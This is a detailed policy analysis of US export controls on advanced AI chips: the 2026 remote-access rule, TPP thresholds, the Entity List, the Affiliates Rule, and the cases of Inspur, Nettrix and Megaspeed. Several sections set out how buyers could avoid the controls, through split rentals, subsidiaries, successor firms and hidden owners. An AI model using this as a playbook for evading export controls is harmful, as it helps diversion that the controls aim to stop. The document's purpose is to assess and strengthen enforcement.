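BIS exempted computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. This spares a common business use with little obvious military value, but it may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model, and a supplier that has already delivered the servers will not see the difference.

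The licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, began the same day and applies to the chips themselves, whatever their use. Unlike the rule on rentals, it lets officials review a company such as Megaspeed before it receives any chips, even if its records show no Chinese customers. BIS considers how well each country enforces export controls and works with US officials, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Suppliers to the exempt US-based companies must report their sales every month, naming the product, the quantity and the end users.

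The rule has at least one large gap. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported them, although it expects officials to fix this. WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court challenge would probably threaten the controls on rental services more than the licences for shipping chips.

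### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Under the limit of 12 million TPP, a data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, because 12 million divided by 15,832 is just under 758.

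Newer chips use up the allowance faster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it, as would 223 of its B300s or four of its large B300 racks. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has withdrawn, would have let each customer import more than twice the allowance every year without a licence.

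Megaspeed would have reached the threshold almost at once. If its first 90 servers held eight chips each, they contained 720 chips, just short of the limit, and it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth. Still, 757 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The leading models of late 2026 take far more computing, so the threshold probably restricts the largest training runs without stopping smaller developers.

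ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right and BIS enforces the rule, it affects far more computing than the Megaspeed listing does.

### Could a customer split its rentals?

BIS counts the computing power that covered companies can use at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share work as a single pool. The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips among networked buildings. But the threshold seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. The 7,000 chips would have more than nine times the threshold's computing power, but none of the operators would need a licence because of these rentals.

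This is harder than it sounds because all the covered companies at a data centre appear to count together, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put an operator over the limit. If the developer connected the ten sites to train one model, the sites might also become linked data centres.

Separately, BIS now reads its 2023 rule as having always required a licence for a chip if a Chinese company paid for it, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. This restriction has no minimum size, so each of the ten operators would need at least 1,400 H100s in total to keep the developer's 700 from exceeding half.

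The developer could still use the ten sites separately, for small experiments or for running finished models. Large training runs are much less practical this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Splitting therefore weakens the rule more for everyday AI services than for training the most advanced models. It would also be hard to detect, since each operator sees only its own contract. The rule lets BIS write to individual suppliers and require licences for sales to particular data centres, but BIS would first have to find out about the other nine rentals. A duty to report large Chinese customers below the threshold would help, but it would also mean more paperwork for harmless ones.

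The 50 per cent reading also matters for past deliveries. If Apex's prepayment made it an indirect purchaser, or if Alibaba used most of a Megaspeed data centre, some of Nvidia's deliveries may have needed licences. BIS has not said publicly that they did. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves, which seems harsh on those that relied on its older advice about cloud services.

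### What sellers and data centres must check

Under a restriction list, a seller compares a customer's name with the names on the list. The new rule is much more demanding, because a chip or server supplier is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows the sale is prohibited, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

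The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests that an operator ask who signs the contract, who benefits from the work, where the ultimate parent is based, whether the customer is acting for someone else, and whether it is using connected sites. The operator has to keep asking these questions, because a customer can change owners or start a different kind of work after the chips arrive. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need one if its use of the chips later crosses the threshold.

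This puts most of the work on the companies best placed to do it. Data centre operators know who pays their bills, which US officials usually don't. Suppliers also have leverage over data centres, which need new chips every few years. But a small operator may lack the staff to trace a customer through several holding companies, and local privacy law could prevent it from sharing what it finds. BIS's presumption treats such an operator much like one that refuses to answer.

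Following a supplier's own rule may not be enough either. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that did this would pass the 50 per cent test. But a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's requirement, while exceeding the 12 million TPP threshold more than six times over.

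### Lists of approved companies

Under an approved list, such as the one for validated end-users, anyone not named has to apply for a licence. The United States also uses this approach for chip designers. A foundry making an advanced chip for a client can't always tell whether it will end up in an AI data centre. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* therefore added checks to help foundries and packaging companies comply. The November 2026 rule goes further and requires a licence for the relevant chips if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised".

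Authorised status depends partly on a designer's location, and Israeli companies do not qualify. Holland & Knight warns that these companies face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Even if an Israeli designer has done nothing wrong and has no Chinese customers, its foundry needs a licence to deliver its chips. Under a restriction list, the foundry could have kept delivering them without one.

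The United Arab Emirates has a similar arrangement for buyers. Advanced chips going there need a licence unless everyone involved in the transaction is on a list of pre-approved parties. This suits a country where a few large, well-known companies build most of the data centres. It would suit Malaysia less well if many smaller operators wanted to compete there.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further, approving data centre companies across the world. A company with "national validated end-user" status could have imported more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). In return, it would have had to review its compliance procedures and its business with arms-embargoed countries. A second, more generous status would have been open only to companies from the United States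 and certain allies, which would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Such conditions give officials something to check and a reason to withdraw approval, but they also favour companies big enough to have a legal department.

### The same customer under three designs

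Suppose a one-year-old company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s, about 31.7 million TPP, from a Malaysian data centre to train a translation model. Its majority shareholder has its headquarters in Shenzhen, and no government has ever named either company. The table shows what would happen under each design on its own. The last column assumes that the United States kept an approved list of cloud customers.

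| | Restriction list | Class rule | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the customer | It can rent the chips | The chip supplier or data centre needs a licence | It must win approval before it can rent without a licence |
| Who has to prove what | Officials must have reasonable cause to name it | Suppliers and the data centre must establish who owns it | The customer must show that it is trustworthy |
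| Harmful customers missed | New companies and any others officials have not noticed | Those with hidden owners, and those below the threshold | Approved customers that later break their promises |
| Harmless customers stopped | Those named by mistake | Chinese-owned businesses refused a licence | New or small companies that cannot afford to apply |

If the translation company is honest, the restriction list gives the best result, while the other designs delay it and perhaps lose it the contract. If the company secretly plans to train models for a Chinese weapons laboratory, the restriction list fails unless officials learn of the plan in time. Under the class rule, the company must apply for a licence, and officials might discover the plan when they review the application. An approved list is more demanding, because the company would need a convincing record, which a new company doesn't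 have.

If the company also hides its Shenzhen shareholder behind a Singaporean director, the class rule may fail as well, because the data centre's operator will find a local owner and conclude that it needs no licence. Only the approved list would still block the company by default, and the company could get past even that with a good enough forgery.

The comparison favours a class rule for large rentals of computing power, because such a rule does not depend on officials discovering each new company and leaves small customers alone. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that the networks that buy restricted goods keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list of names falls behind unless officials keep adding to it. But the class rule was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and nobody yet knows how many customers will hide their owners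 or how many licences BIS will grant. BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, and has not stated what factors it will weigh. A Chinese-owned company with a harmless project therefore has little idea what to put in its application.

Restriction lists still have a use alongside the new rule. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions that CSIS counted in 2026 concerned the Entity List. A listing can also be tougher than the remote-access rule, because it usually carries a presumption of denial. It may be the only effective penalty for a data centre operator in Johor that lies about its customers, since the operator may be beyond the reach of American courts but will eventually need new chips.

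## Covering subsidiaries, successor firms and front companies

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a data centre operator in Johor on the Entity List for lying about its customers, a sister company could still order chips. The list restricts legal persons, and a separately registered company is a different legal person from its parent or sister. Under the standard in force in December 2026, a listing covers the named company and those of its branches in the same country that are not legally separate from it. It does not cover a subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS lists that subsidiary too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the standard excludes even a listed Chinese company's own sales office in Malaysia, unless the seller has information that the goods are meant for the Chinese company.

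An unlisted subsidiary is allowed to buy goods for itself but not for its listed parent, though the seller rarely learns what happens to the goods inside the group.

A list of legal names therefore leaves out some relevant companies from the day it is published. In *China and the U.S. Entity List*, Barboza (2020) found that the list included at least 34 institutes and companies belonging to China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate with long-standing military ties, but left out more than 330 of its affiliates. Some of the listed institutes had set up companies that could apparently still buy American goods. Barboza found no evidence that CETC or its affiliates had tried to evade the restrictions, and they may not have needed to. US officials seem to have deliberately chosen the units closest to the military, so not all of the omissions were mistakes. Some CETC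 affiliates ran joint ventures with American companies such as Cisco and Microsoft.

### Inspur: the parent in 2023, six subsidiaries in 2025

BIS listed Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, on 2 March 2023, saying that it had sought American technology for military supercomputers. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, in The New York Times, reports that companies such as Intel had been selling to a subsidiary rather than to the group itself. The listing did not cover that subsidiary. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with Inspur's subsidiaries, TechRepublic reports.

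Within days of the listing, Inspur registered its main server business, Inspur Electronic Information, at a building about two kilometres from the parent. The New York Times presents the move as a way around the list, whose entries include addresses. The legal separation probably mattered more than the new address, because a listing already covered all of a company's addresses in the same country, but the new address may have made the subsidiary look less suspicious to suppliers that check addresses as well as names.

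BIS listed the subsidiary and five other Inspur units on 25 March 2025, just over two years after the parent. According to the law firm Fredrikson, BIS acknowledged that the earlier listing had left Inspur's subsidiaries free to buy technology that the parent could not. The entry for Inspur Electronic Information gives eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road. These are probably the same building, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave".

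The six units did not include Inspur's American arm, a California company renamed Aivres after the 2023 listing. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least US$5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, more than half of it computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The buyers included Megaspeed and other companies that serve Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that the trade records do not establish that anyone illegally transferred restricted chips to China. According to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, Aivres sold 2,300 Blackwell chips in one deal to an Indonesian telecoms company whose client was a Shanghai AI start-up, and lawyers who examined the deal thought it complied with the rules of the time.

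Inspur and Aivres did not respond to The New York Times. Nvidia told the newspaper that it did not support "diverted products" and that its partners worked with it to keep sales within the export rules. Federal officials have begun to look into Aivres's business.

### Sugon in 2019, Nettrix in 2025

Inspur's subsidiaries belonged to a listed group, but Nettrix, another server maker, says it has no such connection. BIS listed the server maker Sugon in June 2019 for building supercomputers that China's military used. According to Asia Times, Qin Xiaoning, who had been a Sugon vice-president until that December, then led about 200 former Sugon employees in founding Nettrix. By December 2022, Nettrix had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI.

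In August 2024, The New York Times reported that Nettrix's top executives all came from Sugon, that the two companies shared a complex, and that Nettrix had sold servers to several of Sugon's customers. Nettrix replied that it had not helped Sugon bypass the sanctions and that its sales broke no rules. In February of that year, Sugon had told investors that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding relationship with it. Sugon also said it had laid off hundreds of employees after it was added to the US Entity List.

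Those layoffs may innocently explain part of this. Engineers who lose their jobs because of a listing need work, and they will naturally sell what they know how to make to customers they already know. But a vice-president leaving with about 200 colleagues looks more organised than that. Asia Times also found that Qin and two of Sugon's leaders were partners in a fund that owned nearly 13 per cent of Hygon, a listed chip designer.

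BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after the company was founded and nearly eight months after the newspaper's report. It cited Nettrix's own part in developing supercomputers and its manufacturing work for Sugon. It did not accuse Nettrix of being Sugon under another name, so it did not have to prove who was behind the company.

The pattern may be repeating with Changkuai, a newer server company. In July 2026 The Wire China reported that Changkuai's ten recent patent applications all name the same three inventors, who also appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix. Changkuai's website describes its servers in almost the same words as Nettrix's. These are good reasons for officials to investigate, though engineers can change employers without acting on behalf of the old one.

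### How the Affiliates Rule works

BIS tried to solve the subsidiary problem with the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to foreign firms that are at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, and BIS has not changed the rule's text, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

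If the rule returns, a seller will have to work through five steps:

1. Find out who owns each foreign company involved in the sale, and whether any owner is on the Entity List. The rule also covers owners on a separate list of military users and some of those under Treasury sanctions.
2. Add together the stakes of all such owners. If the total is 50 per cent or more, the company is covered.
3. Repeat the test along the chain of ownership. An unlisted company that is covered because of its owners counts as a listed owner of the companies below it.
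4. If the owners' entries carry different terms, apply the strictest. An owner with only 1 per cent can set the terms for the whole company, Mondaq notes, as long as the total reaches 50 per cent.
5. If a listed party owns some of the company but the seller cannot find out how much, resolve the doubt, get a licence or find one of the few exceptions that apply.

BIS would apply strict liability, so a seller that never discovered a listed owner would still have violated the rule, though its ignorance may reduce the penalty.

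The rule covers companies that a listed firm owns but not the firm's own parent, as Kharon points out. It also excludes companies in the United States, even wholly owned ones. The End-User Review Committee can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of diversion, and the affiliate can request this itself. Granting an exemption requires a unanimous vote because it changes the owner's entry.

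### Three ownership structures under the rule

In an example from National Law Review, two companies on the Entity List own 30 per cent and 20 per cent of a third, which is covered because the stakes total exactly 50 per cent. If BIS reviews sales to the larger owner case by case but applies a presumption of denial to the smaller one, the presumption of denial also applies to sales to the third company. If the stakes were 30 and 19 per cent, the rule would not cover the third company.

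If one listed company owns 49 per cent of a cloud firm and appoints most of its board, it probably runs the firm. But the rule is based on ownership, so the firm is not automatically covered. The stake and the board seats are still a red flag, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, and the seller must check whether the goods are going to the listed owner. BIS can also list the firm by name if it has specific evidence against it. The firm would be covered automatically if a second listed company bought 1 per cent of it.

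In the third case, listed company A owns 50 per cent of B, which owns 50 per cent of C. The rule covers B because A owns half of it. All of B's 50 per cent stake in C therefore counts, so the rule covers C too, even though multiplying the two stakes gives A an interest of only 25 per cent in C.

This method can give odd results. If A owned 49 per cent of B and B owned all of C, A would have a 49 per cent interest in C, almost twice as much as before, yet neither B nor C would be covered. By contrast, the last company in a chain of five 50 per cent holdings would be covered, although A's interest in it was only about 3 per cent. The method makes more sense as a rough test of influence than of financial interest, because each 50 per cent owner in the chain can usually block decisions at the company below it.

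### Would the rule have caught Inspur's units and Nettrix?

The Affiliates Rule might not have covered even Inspur's main server business in 2023. BIS called all six units subsidiaries of Inspur Group but did not publish the group's stake in any of them. Reports about Aivres suggest that one important stake was well below half. IBTimes UK reports that court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, another name for Inspur Electronic Information. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns one-third of Aivres's parent. If both accounts refer to the same parent, Inspur Group owned only a third of its main server business, and the rule would not have covered that business until BIS listed it by name.

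The ownership of Aivres is disputed. Asia Times reports the 33 per cent as Inspur's stake in Aivres, and notes unconfirmed claims in China that a different state-owned company now controls it. Who owns Aivres makes no difference under the Affiliates Rule, because Aivres is American. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found a similar gap with RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose with a Chinese parent. Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud as American. Such a company has to follow the export rules if it later ships the chips abroad, but it already has the chips by then.

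Nettrix would probably have escaped as well. It has never published its shareholders, and Sugon says it is not one of them. A seller that knew of no listed owner would have had no percentage to resolve under step five, only the risk that a listed owner turned up later.

### How many firms, and who pays to find them

BIS did not estimate how many companies the Affiliates Rule would cover. It expected 245 more licence applications a year and 35 more requests for exemptions, but those figures are a poor guide to the rule's reach. CETC alone had more than 330 unlisted affiliates in 2020, although listed parties may not have owned half of every affiliate, and many sellers would drop a covered customer rather than apply for a licence.

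The official estimate of the burden is also very narrow, because it leaves out the time spent finding out who owns the customers. BIS allows about half an hour to fill in a licence application and 15 hours for a request to change an entry. On those figures, the extra applications would take all American exporters together about 120 hours a year, and the extra requests about 525. BIS admits that checking ownership may take more time than checking names, especially when the owner is a private company, and that the government's combined screening list would no longer show everyone the restrictions cover.

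BIS argues that companies already check ownership because the Treasury has long applied a 50 per cent ownership test to its sanctions. That is a fair point about banks and big exporters. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, wrote that mostly larger international companies had paid for screening tools with ownership data, and that many more would now need them. It added that no tool has complete data, which makes strict liability look harsh. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* argues that exporters cannot comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* advises them to start budgeting for software.

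None of these briefings estimates the cost of compliance, and law firms benefit when clients worry about it. Still, the rule would make sellers duplicate much work. If 200 suppliers sell to the same Malaysian cloud company, each has to trace its owners, and the suppliers may reach different answers. Officials could trace the owners once and publish the result. BIS has said it may issue guidance on particular companies, as the Treasury does, and may add some covered companies to the Entity List by name.

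### Naming, ownership, control or speed

BIS could close the gap by naming every affiliate, applying an ownership rule, testing who controls a company, or adding names faster. The Inspur and Nettrix cases show how differently these remedies would work.

| Remedy | Inspur's six units | Nettrix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming each affiliate | Covered after two years | Covered more than five years after its founding | Owners can set up companies faster than officials can list them |
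| Ownership rule | Covered at once, but only where listed parties own half or more | Not covered, on the known facts | Owners can stay below 50 per cent, and sellers must trace them |
| Control test | Probably covered at once | Covered only if a listed firm directs it | Sellers can rarely see who controls a company |
| Faster additions | Covered within months | Covered once officials had evidence against it | Needs staff, good information and the will to act |

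Naming each company gives sellers the clearest instructions but makes the most work for officials. BIS says it often had to publish further rules just to add affiliates of companies it had already listed. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, told Barboza that the process was a "cat and mouse game", in which a company can close, change its name and reopen across the street.

An ownership rule removes much of that work and applies to a new subsidiary from its first day. But it covers harmless companies too. A joint venture split equally between a listed Chinese group and an American manufacturer meets the 50 per cent test, even if it makes parts for passenger aircraft. BIS recognised the problem in 2025 and allowed sales to joint ventures with partners from the United States and certain allied countries, but only for about two months. A permanent exemption would make the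 rule easier to defend, provided the American or allied partner could see where the goods went.

BIS has asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would make it harder for a listed firm to avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a company to 49 per cent. At 25 per cent, the rule would cover a company one-third owned by Inspur. It would also cover many companies in which a listed firm was only an investor, and sellers would have to track smaller stakes that change hands more often.

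A control test more directly addresses the worry that a listed firm can decide where the goods go. Evidence of control might include the right to appoint directors, shared managers, a veto over spending or dependence on a single lender. Most of this is in private contracts that a chip seller never sees. Two honest sellers could disagree about the same customer, and a strict liability rule would punish the one that guessed wrong. Control therefore seems a good test for officials to apply, but not one to impose on sellers. The End-User Review Committee can already use evidence of control when it decides whether to list a company by name.

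Officials would need a wider test for successor firms, because the old company may neither own nor control the new one. They could look for a combination of signs, such as shared managers, technology, customers and premises. Shared staff alone should not be enough, or the restrictions would extend to every company that later hired the old firm's engineers. The New York Times found several such signs at Maginfra, a state-owned Chinese server company founded in 2025. Its office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and former Inspur inventors filed many of its patents. It also imported more than US$700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, and it did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

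Faster action would have helped most in the Nettrix case, because much of the evidence was public early. Qin was giving interviews about the new company by April 2020. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, blamed limited resources and called the task "an enormously difficult job" when BIS's annual budget was US$191 million. National Law Review reports that, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, four Republican House committee chairmen have urged the Commerce Department to investigate particular companies one by one.

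The remedies work best together. An ownership rule could cover majority-owned subsidiaries immediately, while officials investigated minority stakes, control and successor firms and published the names they found. Investigators also have to share what they know with the officials who grant licences. In 2026 the US government approved a licence for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

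## How many names a list should hold

Adding names faster would have covered Nettrix sooner, but it would also lengthen a list that already holds more than 3,300 names. Whether that is too many or too few depends on the benefits and drawbacks of each extra name.

### The size of the Entity List

BIS started the Entity List in 1997 with four organisations and seldom used it before 2008. By January 2026 it covered 3,313 organisations from 88 countries, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added 140 a year on average, with a peak of 308 in 2024.

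The pace of additions then slowed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records 143 additions from all countries in 2025, the last of them in October. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the next additions were Megaspeed and six other firms, which BIS listed in November 2026.

*Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies where each listed organisation is and which country the United States was ultimately trying to restrict. The two often differ because officials also list middlemen in other countries.

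| Country | Names in January 2026 (Albertson and colleagues) | Share of listings by location, to March 2025 (Lei and colleagues) | Share by country ultimately targeted (Lei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,097 | 33.2% | 24.8% |
| Russia | Slightly fewer than China | 28.3% | 36.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 186 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | 181 | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Iran | 103 | 3.7% | 15.5% |

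Only a small part of the list concerns AI. Lei and colleagues put 8.5 per cent of listings, or about 300 of the 3,547 additions they found, under semiconductors and advanced computing. They had no separate category for AI, so the 8.5 per cent probably includes chip factories that have little to do with AI and leaves out facial-recognition developers that BIS listed on human rights grounds. The share may be rising. Of the 82 organisations that BIS added in March 2025, 53 were in China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and 12 worked on AI or supercomputers, including the Beijing academy and the six Inspur subsidiaries.

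### Why the counts disagree

Kharon reported more than 3,400 names on the list in September 2025. BIS added 29 in October and removed one in November, yet Albertson and colleagues counted only 3,313 in January. The two counts probably covered different things.

An entry is one line of the list, with its own licence terms. BIS arranges entries by country, so a company with offices in two countries can have two entries. Some entries give only an address. According to BIS, the October 2025 batch consisted of 26 organisations and three addresses, and Mondaq counted 19 address-only entries on the list after that.

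Aliases, or other names for the same organisation, inflate a count, but sellers need them. The American software company Cadence sold chip-design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS described as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a listed institution. Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence, and Miller & Chevalier reports that its penalties and forfeitures came to US$140 million.

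*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, started with 1,120 Chinese entries on three US export lists. Removing aliases left 732 organisations, 425 of them on the Entity List. Grouping companies by owner reduces the number further. The Belfer Center counted 152 affiliates of a single corporate group, Huawei, that the United States had added since May 2019.

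Counts of removals differ too. Lei and colleagues counted 69 removals up to March 2025. The Hinrich Foundation's *Optimizing export controls for critical and emerging technologies* (2024), a summary of a CSIS report, gives about seven a year since 2008, or roughly 110 in all. By either count, BIS has added at least 30 names for each one it has removed.

The Pentagon's 1260H list is much shorter, with 188 companies after the June 2026 update, according to the Washington Examiner. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026) counts 17 new stand-alone companies and 48 new subsidiaries of groups already on the list. With ten removals, the net increase is 55, while The Wire China reported 54. Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that some companies moved from a parent's entry to one of their own, which makes it easy to miscount by one. The total depends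 heavily on whether a reader counts subsidiaries separately. The Federal Register entry for the aircraft maker AVIC names 17 subsidiaries, so AVIC could count as one name or 18.

### What 25 years of listings look like as a network

Lei and colleagues collected 405 official notices published since 1997. A program extracted the names from each notice's table, and a language model then read the surrounding text to find the reason for each listing and the country it was aimed at. For example, if BIS listed a trading company in Dubai for buying drone parts for Iran, that would create a link from the United Arab Emirates to Iran. The result is a map of dated links between countries.

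One index takes the number of listings located in a country, subtracts the number aimed at it, and divides the result by the sum of the two. A country that only hosts middlemen scores 1, and one that is only a target scores −1. Singapore's score has consistently been positive. China scored 0.11 in 2025, meaning about a quarter more listings were located there than were aimed at it. Many Chinese companies are therefore on the list for supplying Russia or Iran, and have nothing to do with China's own army or its AI industry.

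To find campaigns, the researchers scored each listing by the number of earlier listings aimed at the same country within a set period. The scores of four listings in quick succession total 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while those of four listings too far apart to share a period total 0. Using a four-year period, they found that listings build up during a president's term and peak towards its end. Listings aimed at Russia jumped after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and those aimed at China rose sharply from about 2018.

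Lei and colleagues' most important conclusion for the length of a list is that removing one supplier rarely disrupts a whole procurement network. They inferred this from how widely the suppliers are spread. Of the listings aimed at Iran, 100 were in the United Arab Emirates, 87 in Iran and 87 in China, with others scattered more widely. The conclusion is plausible, but they had no records of shipments before and after a listing, and their map shows only the suppliers that US officials found.

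### What happens to a listed company

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, measured how listing affects Chinese firms' accounts. They started with 1,227 firms that had an address in China, found some financial data for 660, and had enough to analyse 149. They compared how each firm's accounts had changed since the year before its listing with the change at similar firms that BIS had not listed. Crosignani and colleagues used a similar method for American suppliers.

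| | Listed Chinese firms | Their American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Albertson and colleagues | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Sample | 149 firms, 2012–2024 | 126 suppliers, 2007–2022 |
| Comparison group | Similar unlisted Chinese firms | US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, without a listed customer |
| Revenue | 58% lower | 8.6% lower |
| Employees | 33% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
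| Profit | No clear change | Lower by a quarter of its average |

The damage to Chinese firms grew with time. Revenue was 35 per cent lower after one year and 82 per cent lower after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. Total assets fell by 36 per cent and cash by 51 per cent. Albertson and colleagues found no clear change in the firms' ability to pay their debts, and concluded that a listing shrinks companies but does not usually close them. But they left out firms with fewer than three years of accounts after the listing, so they would have missed many of the firms that closed.

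The revenue figure may overstate lost capability. If a listed firm moves its sales to an unlisted sister company, as Inspur's structure allowed, its accounts show a loss that the group has not suffered. Unlisted rivals may also win its customers. If a listed firm's sales fall by 20 per cent and its rivals' sales rise by 20 per cent as a result, the comparison shows a gap of about 40 points.

The evidence on research is less favourable to listing. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies that found increases in listed firms' innovation performance, research intensity or patenting. Research intensity is spending on research divided by sales, so it can rise without any extra research. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its sales fall from 100 to 42, its intensity rises from 10 to about 24 per cent. Patent counts don't depend on sales, but a company can file more patents for the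 same amount of work.

A 2007 US rule restricted certain exports to China for military use without relying on a list of names. Firms exposed to it raised their research spending by about half, according to a study that Albertson and colleagues cite. CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports on another study that linked controls between 2007 and 2019 to "more high-quality innovations" by Chinese firms. Restrictions can evidently push companies to develop substitutes, but a company that spends heavily to reproduce a part it used to buy may still be worse off for years.

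Listed firms also find new suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that these firms lost American suppliers and added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also sold more, especially those in US-allied countries. For years, Chinese firms could buy from the Dutch company ASML the kinds of chip-making machines that American rules kept American companies from supplying. Counting suppliers doesn't measure quality or price, and a substitute may be worse or more expensive than the original.

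### What happens to American suppliers

The New York Fed study is the most careful estimate of what listings cost the country that imposes them. Crosignani and colleagues looked at 156 American suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when the government put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. They compared how each supplier's shares moved with how they would normally have moved with the market. On average the shares fell 2.5 per cent further than expected within 20 days, a loss of US$857 million per supplier, or about US$130 billion in total.

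Those billions are investors' estimates of all the future profit the suppliers would lose, not of one year's lost sales. The suppliers were also large companies, so even a small percentage loss is a lot of money. But their accounts also show that revenue and employment fell, and banks lent them less in term loans and at higher interest margins. The researchers found no sign that suppliers replaced their lost Chinese customers with American or allied ones in the three years after a listing.

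Suppliers also pulled back from unlisted Chinese companies. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with these customers than comparable exporters did, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Some probably feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one, or be listed next. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) found that the losses spread to American mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares.

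Most listings probably cost American suppliers much less. Of the 732 Chinese organisations, only 92 had a recorded supply link to an American company. The database relies on public filings and press reports, so it misses many small deals. Even so, a few important customers seem to account for much of the cost. Listing the other organisations may cost suppliers little because those organisations bought little from them, in which case the listings also did little to restrict what the organisations could get.

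### Do these results apply to AI organisations?

They apply only loosely to AI developers. Albertson and colleagues needed three years of accounts after each listing and their data end in 2024, so the sample cannot include 4Paradigm, Zhipu or anyone else BIS has listed since 2023. A young developer can also lose money for years while investors pay for its computing power, so its revenue is a poor guide to what it can build. Revenue would be an even poorer guide for the Beijing academy, which is a non-profit.

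The closest evidence is for computer and electronics makers, whose revenue fell faster after a listing than other firms' revenue did. Their assets and debts showed no clear change, perhaps because the state supported them. This evidence seems a reasonable guide to the effect on a server maker like Inspur. It probably overstates the effect on a Chinese AI developer, because class rules had already restricted the most advanced chips before BIS listed the developer. Neither study covers a cloud company based outside China, such as Megaspeed. A listing should hurt such a company more than the average firm in the samples.

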